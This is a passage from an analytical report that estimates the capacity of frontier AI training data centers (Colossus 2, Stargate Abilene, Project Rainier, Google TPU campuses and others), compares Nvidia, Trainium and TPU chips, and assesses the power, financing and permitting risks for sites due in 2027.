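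The table's higher figure, 676 MW, has less support. By early October, Epoch AI had entered it as a projection for 30 November, assuming that both gas plants would be fully operational by then and power another eight tents. Project documents gave dates in the third and fourth quarters. Drone images from 8 September showed all the turbines installed at Socrates North, but not yet running. Epoch counts the extra capacity as current in its late-November overview, but its timeline for the site includes no direct observation after September. If the northern plant was late, Prometheus could still have been much closer to 536,000 H100-equivalents than to 770,000.

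Earlier estimates of Prometheus were too high for similar reasons. In June 2026, Epoch AI put the site at about 760,000 H100-equivalents as of late May. Its current timeline gives 419,000 for the same date, because the earlier figure counted tents that looked finished from above but weren't operating. Epoch AI removed six buildings from its count in April, five of which were data centers it had mistakenly thought Meta had refitted with 129,000 H100s.

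Epoch projects that further buildings will bring Prometheus to about 1,022 MW of IT power by the third quarter of 2028, but for a training run in 2026 it is clearly smaller than Abilene or Colossus 2.

### Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta

Fairwater is Microsoft's name for a family of AI data centers built to a shared design. The Atlanta site is in Fayetteville, Georgia, south of the city. QTS built it, and Microsoft is the tenant and owns the chips. Land clearing began in April 2023, and the first two buildings opened in October 2025 with about 150,000 GB200s. That briefly made it the largest AI site by computing capacity in Epoch's data.

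Epoch AI estimates that the other two buildings opened in June 2026, doubling the site to about 300,000 chips and 636 MW. Its timeline relies on images from mid-May, when one building still had equipment around it and appeared to be in final testing. The June date could therefore be off by a month or two, but that matters little by December. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them and projects no further growth for the site.

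Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the site as part of an "AI superfactory" that will "train new models on a scale that has previously been impossible", with a dedicated network linking it to other Fairwater sites. But when Microsoft announced the site, it did not disclose the cost or annual electricity consumption, as SiliconANGLE (2025) noted, and said only that the Fairwater network as a whole would use "multigigawatts". The company also said it had spread the sites across several regions to get enough power.

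Atlanta was larger than Abilene for most of the past year, though it gets less attention. At the end of 2025 it had 388,000 H100-equivalents to Abilene's 255,000, and in the summer of 2026 it had 769,000 to Abilene's 509,000. Abilene led for about three weeks in late May and early June, but it took a lasting lead only when its last two buildings opened. If OpenAI trains at Atlanta, as Epoch thinks likely, its largest run before November could have taken place there, depending on how much of the site Microsoft keeps for itself.

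### Which sites have trained a released model

Colossus 1 has the clearest record. When xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, it said it had trained the model there, and in July it said it had used the site for Grok 4 too. Around the time of Grok 3's release, xAI also reported running jobs on more than 150,000 of the site's GPUs, according to Epoch AI. Grok 4 is the largest run in Epoch's data with a known estimate, and the site used for it had at most 340 MW of IT power, well short of a gigawatt.

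The best evidence for Colossus 2 is SpaceX's statement about Grok 5, which establishes that a large training run was under way there in May 2026. The site had about 556,000 H100-equivalents at the time, but the statement doesn't establish how many of them the run used or whether it produced a released model.

The link between site and model is weaker still at the other three. Epoch AI lists who uses each site but doesn't tie any particular model to it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and its *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Abilene and Atlanta had both been running for almost a year by then, so OpenAI could have done some of the training at either. The timing doesn't show which one it used, or whether it used a different site.

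## Clusters built on Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU chips

Amazon designs the Trainium AI chip, and Google designs the TPU (tensor processing unit). Google uses TPUs for its Gemini models, and Anthropic trains Claude on both companies' chips as well as on Nvidia's. A list of Nvidia sites therefore omits much of the hardware that these two leading AI developers use.

### How the chips differ for training

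A large model doesn't fit in the memory of one chip, so developers split it across many chips, which must exchange partial results throughout training. Chip designers use very fast links within each group of chips and a slower network between groups. For Nvidia's H100, SemiAnalysis gives speeds of 450 gigabytes a second per chip inside a group and 50 outside it. A chip's memory and the size of its group therefore matter for training, as well as its peak computing speed.

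The table compares the main chips. Speeds are peak rates in trillions of operations a second. The Amazon figures come from *Trainium2 Architecture* and *Trainium3 Architecture*, both from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. The TPU figures come from Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)*, and the Blackwell speeds come from Tom's Hardware.

| Chip | 16-bit speed (BF16) | 8-bit speed (FP8) | Memory (GB) | Chips in one fast-linked group | H100s matched, 16-bit | H100s matched, 8-bit |
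|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 990 | 1,979 | 80 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (B300) | 2,500 | 5,000 | 288 | 72 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Trainium2 | 667 | 1,299 | 96 | 64 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Trainium3 | 671 | 2,517 | 144 | 64 or 144 | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| TPU v5p | 459 | 459 | 95 | 8,960 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | 918 | 918 | 32 | 256 | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| TPU7x (Ironwood) | 2,307 | 4,614 | 192 | 9,216 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

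Ironwood is nearly as fast as a Blackwell chip, while Trainium2 is slower than even an H100. For Trainium3 and the older TPUs, the comparison depends on the number format. Trainium3 is twice as fast as Trainium2 in 8-bit arithmetic but no faster in 16-bit. The two older TPUs are no faster with 8-bit numbers than with 16-bit, because Ironwood was the first TPU to support the 8-bit format, as XPU.pub notes. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speeds, so they overstate the performance of Trainium3 and understate that of the older TPUs for any run that uses 16-bit arithmetic.

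Amazon (2025) made Trainium3 generally available in December 2025, but the more than one million Amazon chips Anthropic was using in April 2026 were Trainium2s. Anthropic expected large amounts of Trainium3 later that year. Google announced its eighth-generation TPUs in April 2026, with one chip for training (TPU 8t) and another mainly for running models (TPU 8i). That November, Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed both as "coming soon" for customers. Google may already have been using them internally, but Ironwood is the newest TPU known to be widely available.

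*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives TPU 8t's peak speed only in 4-bit arithmetic, at 12,600 trillion operations a second. It says that 4-bit numbers double the chip's throughput, which implies about 6,300 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, or 3.2 times the speed of an H100.

#### UltraServers and pods

Amazon calls its group of fast-linked chips an UltraServer. The Trainium2 version joins four servers of 16 chips each. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 Architecture*, a chip can exchange 1,024 gigabytes a second with others in its own server, but only 256 with the other three servers. Its share of the bandwidth to the network outside the UltraServer is about 25 gigabytes a second. The larger Trainium3 version joins 144 chips and does 8-bit arithmetic about as fast as Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips.

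Google's groups, called pods, are far larger. According to figures in Tom's Hardware, an Ironwood pod can do nearly 120 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as that Nvidia rack. But this overstates the practical advantage, because each chip in a pod links directly to only six neighbors, and data for other chips must pass through the chips in between. In a block of 1,024 chips, the longest path takes 16 steps.

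That layout suits training in which chips mostly exchange data with their neighbors. It is slower for models that send each token to different parts of the neural network, as many newer ones do, because any chip may need data from any other. Google kept the layout for TPU 8t but gave TPU 8i a different one, in which data takes at most seven steps between any two chips.

### How many Trainium2 chips match an H100

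At the 8-bit speeds in the table, it takes about 1.5 Trainium2s to match one H100 (1,979 ÷ 1,299). The ratio is the same for 16-bit arithmetic. Matching one Blackwell chip takes nearly four Trainium2s.

The gap is smaller per megawatt because a Trainium2 uses less power, about 500 watts according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI estimates that New Carlisle had 300,000 H100-equivalents and 398 MW of IT power in June 2025. That works out to about 1,150 Trainium2s per megawatt, or 870 watts per chip including its share of the servers and network. The site therefore had about 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, slightly more than Colossus 1 had with H100s. Abilene's Blackwell chips provide about 1,240.

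Figures from Ron Diamant, the Amazon engineer who leads the design of Trainium, support this ratio. He said that Project Rainier needed roughly a gigawatt and could reach 1,300 exaflops (Albergotti, 2025, *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude*). That is the peak 8-bit performance of a million Trainium2s, or 656,000 H100-equivalents. At 750 H100-equivalents per megawatt, these chips would need about 870 MW of IT power, or 1.05 GW of facility power using Epoch's usual ratio of facility to IT power for Amazon.

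Epoch AI expects the New Carlisle buildings due in 2028 to hold Trainium3 chips, and projects that they will provide about 1,045 H100-equivalents per megawatt, 39 percent more than with Trainium2. But the same projection implies fewer chips per megawatt, so the new buildings would do about 28 percent less 16-bit arithmetic for the same power.

Amazon advertises a much bigger improvement, with up to 4.4 times the computing performance of a Trainium2 UltraServer and four times the energy efficiency. The performance gain comes partly from having more chips in the group, since each chip is only about twice as fast. If the efficiency figure also described peak 8-bit arithmetic, 144 Trainium3s would need only about ten percent more power than 64 Trainium2s, which is hard to believe. Amazon is probably measuring something else, such as how efficiently the chips serve users.

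### Project Rainier

Project Rainier is the set of Trainium clusters that Amazon built for Anthropic, the largest of which is the campus near New Carlisle, Indiana. DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025) describes 1,200 acres of former farmland with 30 planned buildings. Epoch AI estimates a cost of $39.3 billion for the 18 buildings it counts as running, much more than the $11 billion in that title, probably because its figure includes the chips.

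SemiAnalysis found that the buildings have the same design as AWS cloud data centers from five years earlier, with air cooling throughout. Amazon could therefore repeat a familiar building many times, and the campus grew quickly. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, with chip counts calculated from the H100-equivalents.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | H100-equivalents | Approximate chips |
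|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 7 | 398 MW | 300,000 | 460,000 Trainium2s |
| December 2025 | 11 | 626 MW | 471,000 | 720,000 Trainium2s |
| March 2026 | 16 | 910 MW | 686,000 | 1,050,000 Trainium2s |
| October 2026 | 18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | The same, plus perhaps 100,000 Trainium3s |

The first row has the best support, because it roughly matches the 500,000 chips the head of AWS mentioned that October. The last row has the least support, as satellite images from early June 2026 showed generators and cooling equipment still under construction around Buildings 17 and 18. Epoch AI had earlier expected the site to reach this size in June. Its October date adds four months to the usual wait after a roof is finished, to allow for this equipment.

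Epoch's summary of the site mentions only Trainium2s, but its figures for Buildings 17 and 18 imply newer chips. The two buildings add 132,000 H100-equivalents for 127 MW, or about 1,040 per megawatt, almost exactly the ratio Epoch projects for the Trainium3 buildings. If they hold Trainium2s instead, the campus has about 780,000 H100-equivalents, not 818,000.

#### The million chips and the Mississippi sites

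In October 2025, Amazon said that Rainier had nearly half a million Trainium2s and that Claude would run on more than a million by the end of the year. Albergotti reported that Claude was already running on a million. He also reported, citing an unnamed source, that Rainier was spread across Indiana, Mississippi and Pennsylvania, which would mean the million chips were never all at New Carlisle.

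Epoch AI's data fit Amazon's timetable better. Besides New Carlisle, Epoch AI lists two Amazon sites in Mississippi as used by Anthropic. The larger, the Madison Mega Site, has had about 210,000 H100-equivalents since June 2025, or 320,000 chips if they are all Trainium2s. Adding New Carlisle gives about 780,000 chips in October 2025 and just over a million in late December. Chips at the Pennsylvania site could have brought the total to a million sooner, but Epoch AI's list doesn't include that site.

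The second Mississippi site, Ridgeland, opened in May 2026 with about 170,000 H100-equivalents. In June, Epoch AI expected Madison to grow to 510,000 by mid-September. If it did, Amazon's three sites together now have about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, roughly as many as Colossus 2. The same projections put New Carlisle's latest expansion four months too early, so Madison may also be behind schedule.

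#### What Anthropic runs there

Anthropic says it uses its Trainium2s "to train and serve Claude". According to Albergotti, most of Rainier's chips were serving users in October 2025. Anthropic used some of the others for training in the evening, then paused those runs during the day, when more people were using Claude. These pauses limit the size of a run, because chips that train eight hours a night do only a third of the operations they could do around the clock.

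The balance between training and serving customers may have shifted since then. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. That bill covers every supplier, so Anthropic could still be using Rainier mainly to serve customers and doing more of its training elsewhere.

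In April 2026, Anthropic committed more than $100 billion to AWS over ten years for up to 5 GW of new capacity built on Trainium2 through Trainium4 chips. The planned expansion of New Carlisle would supply only about 1.1 GW of that, and not before 2028.

### Google's regional campuses

Google spreads its TPUs across many campuses, often several within about an hour of each other, and none is as large as New Carlisle or Colossus 2. Epoch AI lists 17 in the United States, of which 13 were running at the end of May 2026. The largest of these, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000 H100-equivalents. The table groups the campuses by location and gives Epoch's June projections for the end of the year.

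| Area | Campuses | End of May 2026 (H100-equivalents) | Projected for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Ohio | Columbus, New Albany, Lancaster | 520,000 | 640,000 |
| Eastern Nebraska and western Iowa | Omaha, Papillion, Lincoln, Council Bluffs | 440,000 | 510,000 |
| Oklahoma | Pryor | 310,000 | 310,000 |
| Western states | The Dalles, Storey County, Mesa | 260,000 | 350,000 |
| South of Dallas | Midlothian, Red Oak | 100,000 | 220,000 |
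| Not yet open in May | Fort Wayne, Kansas City, Cedar Rapids, Goodnight | 0 | 620,000 |
| Total | 17 campuses | 1.6 million | 2.6 million |

In May, these campuses together had more than twice the capacity of New Carlisle, then the largest single site by Epoch's current estimates. The three in central Ohio alone matched Stargate Abilene's capacity. Google advertises software that can train one model on more than a million TPUs, so its largest run doesn't have to fit on one campus, though the connections between campuses limit how well training across them works.

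The total may understate the capacity Google can devote to Gemini, because Epoch AI concentrates on data centers that opened in 2024 or later and Google has been installing TPUs for a decade. But it could instead be too high, because Epoch names Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, as the only user of these campuses, while Google also rents TPUs to outside customers and uses them for products such as Search and Maps.

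### Anthropic's TPU agreements

One of those customers is Anthropic, which signed an agreement with Google in October 2025. gentic.news reports that the agreement is for up to a million TPUs, and Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity* reports that it covers 1 GW coming online during 2026. That would match Rainier in power and possibly far exceed it in computing capacity.

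Anthropic (2026) announced another agreement in April, with Google and Broadcom, which supplies Google with TPUs. It covers "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs starting in 2027, so none of this capacity can contribute to a training run in 2026. According to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*, Broadcom told investors that Anthropic would get about 3.5 GW through the company "as part of" the larger commitment. The full amount may therefore be higher.

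Anthropic has now committed more money to Google than to Amazon. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that it must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110.0 billion to Amazon. Anthropic owes this whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver it. Broadcom may also finance up to $42 billion of Anthropic's infrastructure, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). These commitments are good evidence that Anthropic expects to keep using these chips, but they don't guarantee that the capacity will arrive on time.

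### Evidence that frontier models train on these chips

Anthropic says it trains Claude on Trainium2, and The Decoder's *Anthropic signs multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* lists Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs as its training hardware. The stock-market filing describes software that assigns each job to a suitable chip at one of several cloud providers. Anthropic says the software took years to build, which suggests that moving work between kinds of chips is difficult even for a company that does it routinely.

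Vahdat, Google's chief technologist for AI infrastructure, writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that TPUs have been "powering leading foundation models, including Gemini, for years". "Powering" could mean running the models as well as training them. But Google designed TPU 8t with Google DeepMind specifically for large-scale pretraining, which would be odd if Gemini trained on other hardware. ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) also distinguishes Google from other cloud companies by its long record of building its own training chips, although Amazon, with Trainium, is an exception.

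These statements establish that companies train frontier models on Trainium and TPUs, but not which chips trained any particular version of Claude or Gemini, or how many were used in its largest training run.

### Comparing these clusters with Nvidia's

A ranking limited to Nvidia sites would omit two record-holders in Epoch AI's series. Google's Papillion campus was the first, in August 2024, with 80,000 H100-equivalents. New Carlisle took the record in June 2025, regained it that December and set a new one in March 2026. Even with New Carlisle added, a ranking of single sites would miss most of Google's capacity.

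Raw chip counts overstate the computing power of Trainium2 clusters relative to Blackwell ones. The half-million Trainium2s that Amazon announced in October 2025 outnumber the roughly 400,000 Blackwells that Abilene will have when complete, but they do only about a third as much 8-bit arithmetic. H100-equivalents compare only peak speeds, and how much of the peak a company gets from a Trainium depends partly on how well its engineers have adapted their software.

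Outsiders also know less about these clusters than about those built on Nvidia chips. Nvidia sells to many companies, and buyers such as SpaceX sometimes publish both the number of chips and the power of the servers. Google and Amazon mostly install their chips in their own buildings. Google doesn't publish Ironwood's power consumption, so XPU.pub inferred about a kilowatt per chip from Google's statement that a pod of 9,216 needs nearly 10 MW. The 10 MW figure implies over 2,100 H100-equivalents per megawatt, far more than Blackwell achieves at Abilene. The real advantage is probably smaller, because a site also has to power storage and other equipment that the figure may not include.

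The chip generation can matter even more than the power estimate. A million TPUs would equal 2.3 million H100s if they were all Ironwoods but fewer than half a million if they were all Trilliums, and Google's buildings look much the same from above with either. For Anthropic's newer contracts, outsiders often don't know which buildings to look at. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) found that Anthropic had contracted for 15 GW by October 2026, of which only 5.9 to 9.6 GW was tied to specific sites.

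## The sites due in 2027 and what could delay them

Companies have announced tens of gigawatts of new AI capacity, but few of the largest new sites will open in time for a training run that ends in 2027. The table gives Epoch AI's projections of each site's total capacity on the dates shown.

| Site | Likely user | Date | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar Rapids, Iowa (first phase) | Possibly Meta | December 2026 | 448 MW | 510,000 |
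| Fairwater Wisconsin (two buildings) | OpenAI, Microsoft | February 2027 | 737 MW | 889,000 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI and its customers | March 2027 | 1,776 MW | About 2.1 million |
| Goodnight, Texas | Google DeepMind | October 2027 | 1,006 MW | 2.0 million |
| Cedar Rapids (both phases) | Possibly Meta | November 2027 | 1,133 MW | 2.3 million |
| New Carlisle | Anthropic | March 2028 | 1,925 MW | 1.7 million |
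| Fairwater Wisconsin (all buildings) | OpenAI, Microsoft | May 2028 | 2,263 MW | 4.5 million |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (first phase) | Meta | December 2028 | 1,117 MW | 2.8 million |
| Stargate New Mexico | OpenAI | December 2028 | 1,750 MW | 5.1 million |

The figure of 2.1 million for Colossus 2 is based on the assumption that its new chips will do as much arithmetic per megawatt as its current ones. Epoch gives most of its dates a margin of error of six months either way, and thinks delays are more likely than early openings.

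Some of the figures for late 2027 depend on a new generation of chips. Abilene's Blackwell chips provide about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, but Epoch's projections imply about 2,200 for the last four buildings at Goodnight and 2,500 for the second phase at Cedar Rapids. Epoch lists Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, as part of Goodnight's hardware. If Rubin were late and the owners installed Blackwells throughout, Goodnight would have about 1.2 million H100-equivalents and Cedar Rapids 1.4 million, both slightly less than Colossus 2 has now.

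### Whether any site will overtake Colossus 2 in 2027

In June 2026, Epoch AI wrote that no data center would have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. That still holds, but a larger site may now come later than that. At the time, Epoch expected Goodnight to pass Colossus 2 in October 2027, with 2.0 million H100-equivalents to Colossus 2's 1.1 million. It expected Cedar Rapids to follow with 3.5 million in November and Hyperion with 3.7 million in January 2028.

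Since then Colossus 2 has grown to 1.475 million. Epoch has cut its November figure for Cedar Rapids by about a third and moved Hyperion's opening to the end of 2028. On current projections, Goodnight never overtakes Colossus 2, and Cedar Rapids overtakes it by about 7 percent, far less than the margin of error. Fairwater Wisconsin would be the first site clearly larger than Colossus 2, in May 2028, and only if Colossus 2 stopped growing in March 2027.

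Epoch had also expected the record for computing capacity at a single site to return to its trend of growing 3.3 times a year once Cedar Rapids and Hyperion were complete. That now looks unlikely unless Colossus 2 becomes much bigger. The trend would put the record at about 4.6 million H100-equivalents in November 2027, twice what Epoch projects for Cedar Rapids. The capacity of the largest site would grow only about 1.5 times in the year to November 2027, while the trend in training compute is growth of four to five times a year.

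Goodnight's last buildings are due to open in October 2027, so a three-month run that started there then would end in January 2028. For runs that finish in 2027, companies will mostly have to rely on sites that are already open. Of these, only Colossus 2 has a large expansion due early in the year.

### How firm the other dates are

Google confirmed to Cleanview that it is building Goodnight with Crusoe, the developer of Stargate Abilene. In June, Epoch AI expected the first building to open that month. By July, Epoch AI's *Goodnight* put the opening in December, although a regulatory filing gave 12 September. The expected completion date was still October 2027, so Crusoe would have to open four buildings totaling 800 MW between February and October.

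A filing for Goodnight's sixth building gives a completion date of 30 July 2027, and fitting out the interior normally takes another one to three months. Epoch also cites Abilene, which it expected to take two years and two months but which took about two and a half years. At the same pace, Goodnight would be finished around November 2027.

Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* describes October satellite images of the site's first phase, which show three finished buildings with all their chillers in place. Many cars and trucks were still parked outside, which suggests that crews were testing equipment. A spokesperson for QTS, the developer, gave the dates for both phases in July 2025, so the late 2027 date for the second phase is a forecast made more than two years ahead.

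Microsoft changed its plans for Fairwater Wisconsin during construction. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that four buildings would use 3.3 GW by late 2027. By May 2026 Microsoft had regraded part of the land for a different design, which brings the total to eleven buildings. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now projects 2,263 MW of IT power, or roughly 2.7 to 3.2 GW of facility power, which is about 0.1 to 0.6 GW below the earlier projection. The projected completion date has slipped by about eight months, and the new date assumes an average construction time of two years after the grading.

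The later Stargate sites will add little in 2027. Vantage has promised the first building in Shackelford County for late 2026, and Epoch AI estimated in June that the building would have about 310,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects the rest of that site, and the site in Milam County, Texas, at the end of 2028. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* estimates that the Milam site would have 857 MW of IT power. A permit for the New Mexico site gives the end of 2027 as the date for storm drain work. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* adds a year to that date because none of the buildings had a finished roof in June.

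Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that the first 800 MW of OpenAI's biggest project, in Ohio, should open in 2028 and that construction will continue until 2032. Abilene will therefore probably remain OpenAI's largest Stargate site for nearly all of 2027. Stargate UAE is the site most likely to overtake it. In June, Epoch expected Stargate UAE to reach 2.0 million H100-equivalents by January 2028.

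### Two forecasts for Colossus 2

Epoch AI now projects that Colossus 2 will reach 1,776 MW by March 2027, up from its August projection of 1,531 MW by February. In early December, Musk posted that the site's IT power would double in about 30 days. Doubling Epoch's current estimate of 1,246 MW would give about 2.5 GW by early January, as TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍* calculates.

There are some reasons to take Musk's figure seriously. Part of the third building apparently opened about three months before Epoch's date for it. The figure also fits other statements from the company. With Colossus 1, SpaceX would have about 2.8 GW, within the 2.5 to 3 GW that its chief financial officer projected for the end of 2026. Filling another 1,246 MW would take around 600,000 Blackwell chips, close to the 660,000 that the company reportedly planned to add. But these statements probably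 reflect the same plan, so they don't confirm one another.

The physical evidence favors Epoch. In August, Epoch AI estimated that cooling under construction or planned would bring the site's total to about 1.39 GW, and that mobile coolers could raise this to 1.5 GW. For Musk to be right, SpaceX must have added about another gigawatt of cooling since then. The fastest growth Epoch has recorded at the site is 456 MW in ten weeks, between April and June 2026. Musk's schedule requires nearly three times that growth in less than half the time.

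His record on this site is also poor. He announced in January 2026 that it had reached a gigawatt, but it didn't do so until about five months later. With a similar delay now, it would reach 2.5 GW around June 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a firm that is optimistic about SpaceX, describe Colossus 2 adding nearly 2 GW in just under a year. That is about 170 MW a month, which would bring it to 2.5 GW in July 2027.

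With Blackwell chips, a 2.5 GW site would have about 3 million H100-equivalents, twice as many as Colossus 2 has now. If it reached that size by mid-2027, a long training run could still finish that year.

### SpaceX's plan for 2027

SpaceX plans to build far more than Colossus 2. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) reports that Musk said in August 2026 the company would "conservatively" add 6 to 8 GW in 2027 and might add over 10. By November the target was about 13 GW. Epoch AI estimates that the 99 AI data centers in its database now have 15.7 GW of IT power in total, so SpaceX would be adding almost as much in one year.

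SemiAnalysis thinks this is possible. Knuhtsen and colleagues counted 3.6 GW under construction in November and had identified sites for more than 9 GW. They expect SpaceX to take about four months to finish a building in Mississippi, compared with about five for its latest one in Memphis. Other developers take much longer. GlobeSt reports between just over a year and 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation.

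Those numbers support the August target better than the November one. If each project takes four to five months, keeping 3.6 GW under construction would let SpaceX complete about 9 to 11 GW a year. To complete 13 GW in a year, it would need to keep 4.3 to 5.4 GW under construction, and every building would need chips and electricity as soon as it was ready.

Morgan Stanley analyst Adam Jonas expects slower growth. NextBigFuture's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center* reports that he projects about 8 GW for SpaceX in 2028 and 16 GW by 2030. Musk wants a portfolio of 20 GW by the end of 2027 but expects about 15 GW, according to New Project Media's *Musk says SpaceX targeting 20 GW of AI power and cooling infrastructure*.

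SemiAnalysis has underestimated SpaceX before, as with the power supply at Colossus 2. Still, 15 GW at the end of 2027 would be nearly twice what Jonas expects at the end of 2028, and the case for it assumes a construction speed that SpaceX has achieved on only a few buildings. A total closer to the original 6 to 8 GW seems more likely. SpaceX also intends to reserve most of its new capacity for outside customers and will spread it over several locations, so little of it may be available to any one training run.

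### Power

Hyperion is the clearest case of a site delayed by its power supply. Satellite images from September 2026 show three of its nine buildings complete and most of the others well advanced. Yet Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* projects no capacity until the end of 2028, when the utility Entergy expects to finish two gas plants totaling 1,508 MW beside the campus. That date is about a year later than Epoch expected in June. Some buildings could start sooner if Entergy can supply them from the existing grid, but Epoch's timeline doesn't include that possibility.

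Meta's full plans for its Louisiana site need much more power. Opportunity Louisiana's *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project* gives a target of 5 GW of IT capacity, while Epoch projects about 2.1 GW by the end of 2029. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta and Entergy plan ten gas plants for the site, totaling 7.5 GW, which would increase the capacity of Louisiana's grid by more than 30 percent.

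At Cedar Rapids, a QTS subsidiary has requested 616 MW of power. That matches Epoch's estimate for the first phase, but the full site would need more than twice as much. The second phase would supply most of the computing capacity projected for November 2027, so meeting that date depends on additional power, and Epoch cites no request for it.

Developers can avoid some of these waits by generating their own electricity. Cleanview reports that four of Goodnight's buildings will use the grid and two will run only on gas turbines at the site. The New Mexico campus will have no grid connection and will use up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells. SpaceX has gone furthest with this approach, but SemiAnalysis projects that after July 2027, Colossus 2 will have over 300 MW less power than it needs. Knuhtsen and colleagues found just over 8 GW of power for the more than 9 GW of data centers that SpaceX plans.

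A new grid connection could close the power gap at Colossus 2. In mid-2026, Cleanview found that the site had no utility power. On 29 November, Musk said SpaceX was connecting it to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's federal power company, through a 500-kilovolt line that would supply almost a gigawatt. But Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) notes that TVA hasn't confirmed the amount, the date or the line, and that its last documented approval was only for something above 100 MW. It therefore isn't clear that the connection will be ready by July.

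### Money

In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter, according to a summary in its *AI data centers*. After that, the companies as a group would have to borrow, sell shares or use their savings to keep building at the same rate. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5 percent, and Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending.

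Epoch AI concluded in an August case study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier AI compute. The study covers only one company and came out before the autumn decline, but its conclusion is still plausible for most of 2027 because the companies have already started building the sites due that year. A shortage of money would probably do more harm to projects planned for 2028 and later.

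But even a site under construction isn't fully paid for. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of server power costs $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. The second phase at Cedar Rapids would cost about $26 billion by Epoch's figures. A company can order much of the hardware after construction has begun, so an owner short of money could finish the buildings and delay installing it.

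Funding is a bigger risk for SpaceX than for the large cloud companies. At the $50 billion per gigawatt that Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assume, 13 GW would cost $650 billion. They expected Amazon and Google to spend $300 to $500 billion each in 2027, and both are much more profitable than SpaceX.

OpenAI's Ohio campus relies on financial support from Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips for it. Deutscher writes that Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 GW and would reportedly cover up to $105 billion of the developer's losses if OpenAI abandoned the lease and the developer had to sell the site. The guarantee makes the project easier to finance, but a fall in demand for AI could hurt OpenAI and Nvidia at the same time.

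### Permits and local opposition

Gas turbines need air permits. At Colossus 1, xAI first ran turbines without permits under a county rule that exempted generators in place for less than a year. gentic.news reports that in January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency began requiring permits for large gas turbines even when they are temporary. The change makes it harder for other developers to do the same.

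Mississippi has permitted 41 turbines for Colossus 2, according to *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid* (Faisal, 2026). Cleanview counted 59 there in May, so some may lack permits. The NAACP's lawsuit over the turbines is therefore still a risk to the site, though Colossus 2 more than doubled its capacity in the seven months after the group sued.

SpaceX also faces noise complaints from nearby residents. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that it is trying to buy hundreds of homes in the area to settle the complaints and house construction workers. Other developers have met opposition too. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) described objections to the New Mexico site, and concerns elsewhere about tax breaks, air pollution and how few permanent jobs the sites create. Developers began clearing the New Mexico site at about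 the same time and were putting up the main buildings by June 2026.

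## From chips and days to the size of a training run

The largest run a site could support is the product of four numbers:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

Outsiders can estimate the first two fairly well. The other two depend on how a company uses the hardware, and companies seldom publish them.

### Chips and peak speed

A run usually gets fewer chips than the site has. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for a training run and kept the other eight as spares, which did less urgent work in the meantime. At Abilene, the same practice would leave about 356,000 of 400,000 chips for the run.

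Peak speed depends on the chip and the number format. Nvidia advertises 360×10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic (BF16) for a rack of 72 GB200s. This figure also depends on skipping zeros, so *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) halves it, then divides by 72 to get 2.5×10^15 per chip. Reflection used 2.25×10^15 for its version of the B300. If Abilene's B300s are the same version, the site is a little slower than the usual estimates assume. Blackwell chips are faster with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, but the calculations below use 16-bit speeds.

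### Utilization

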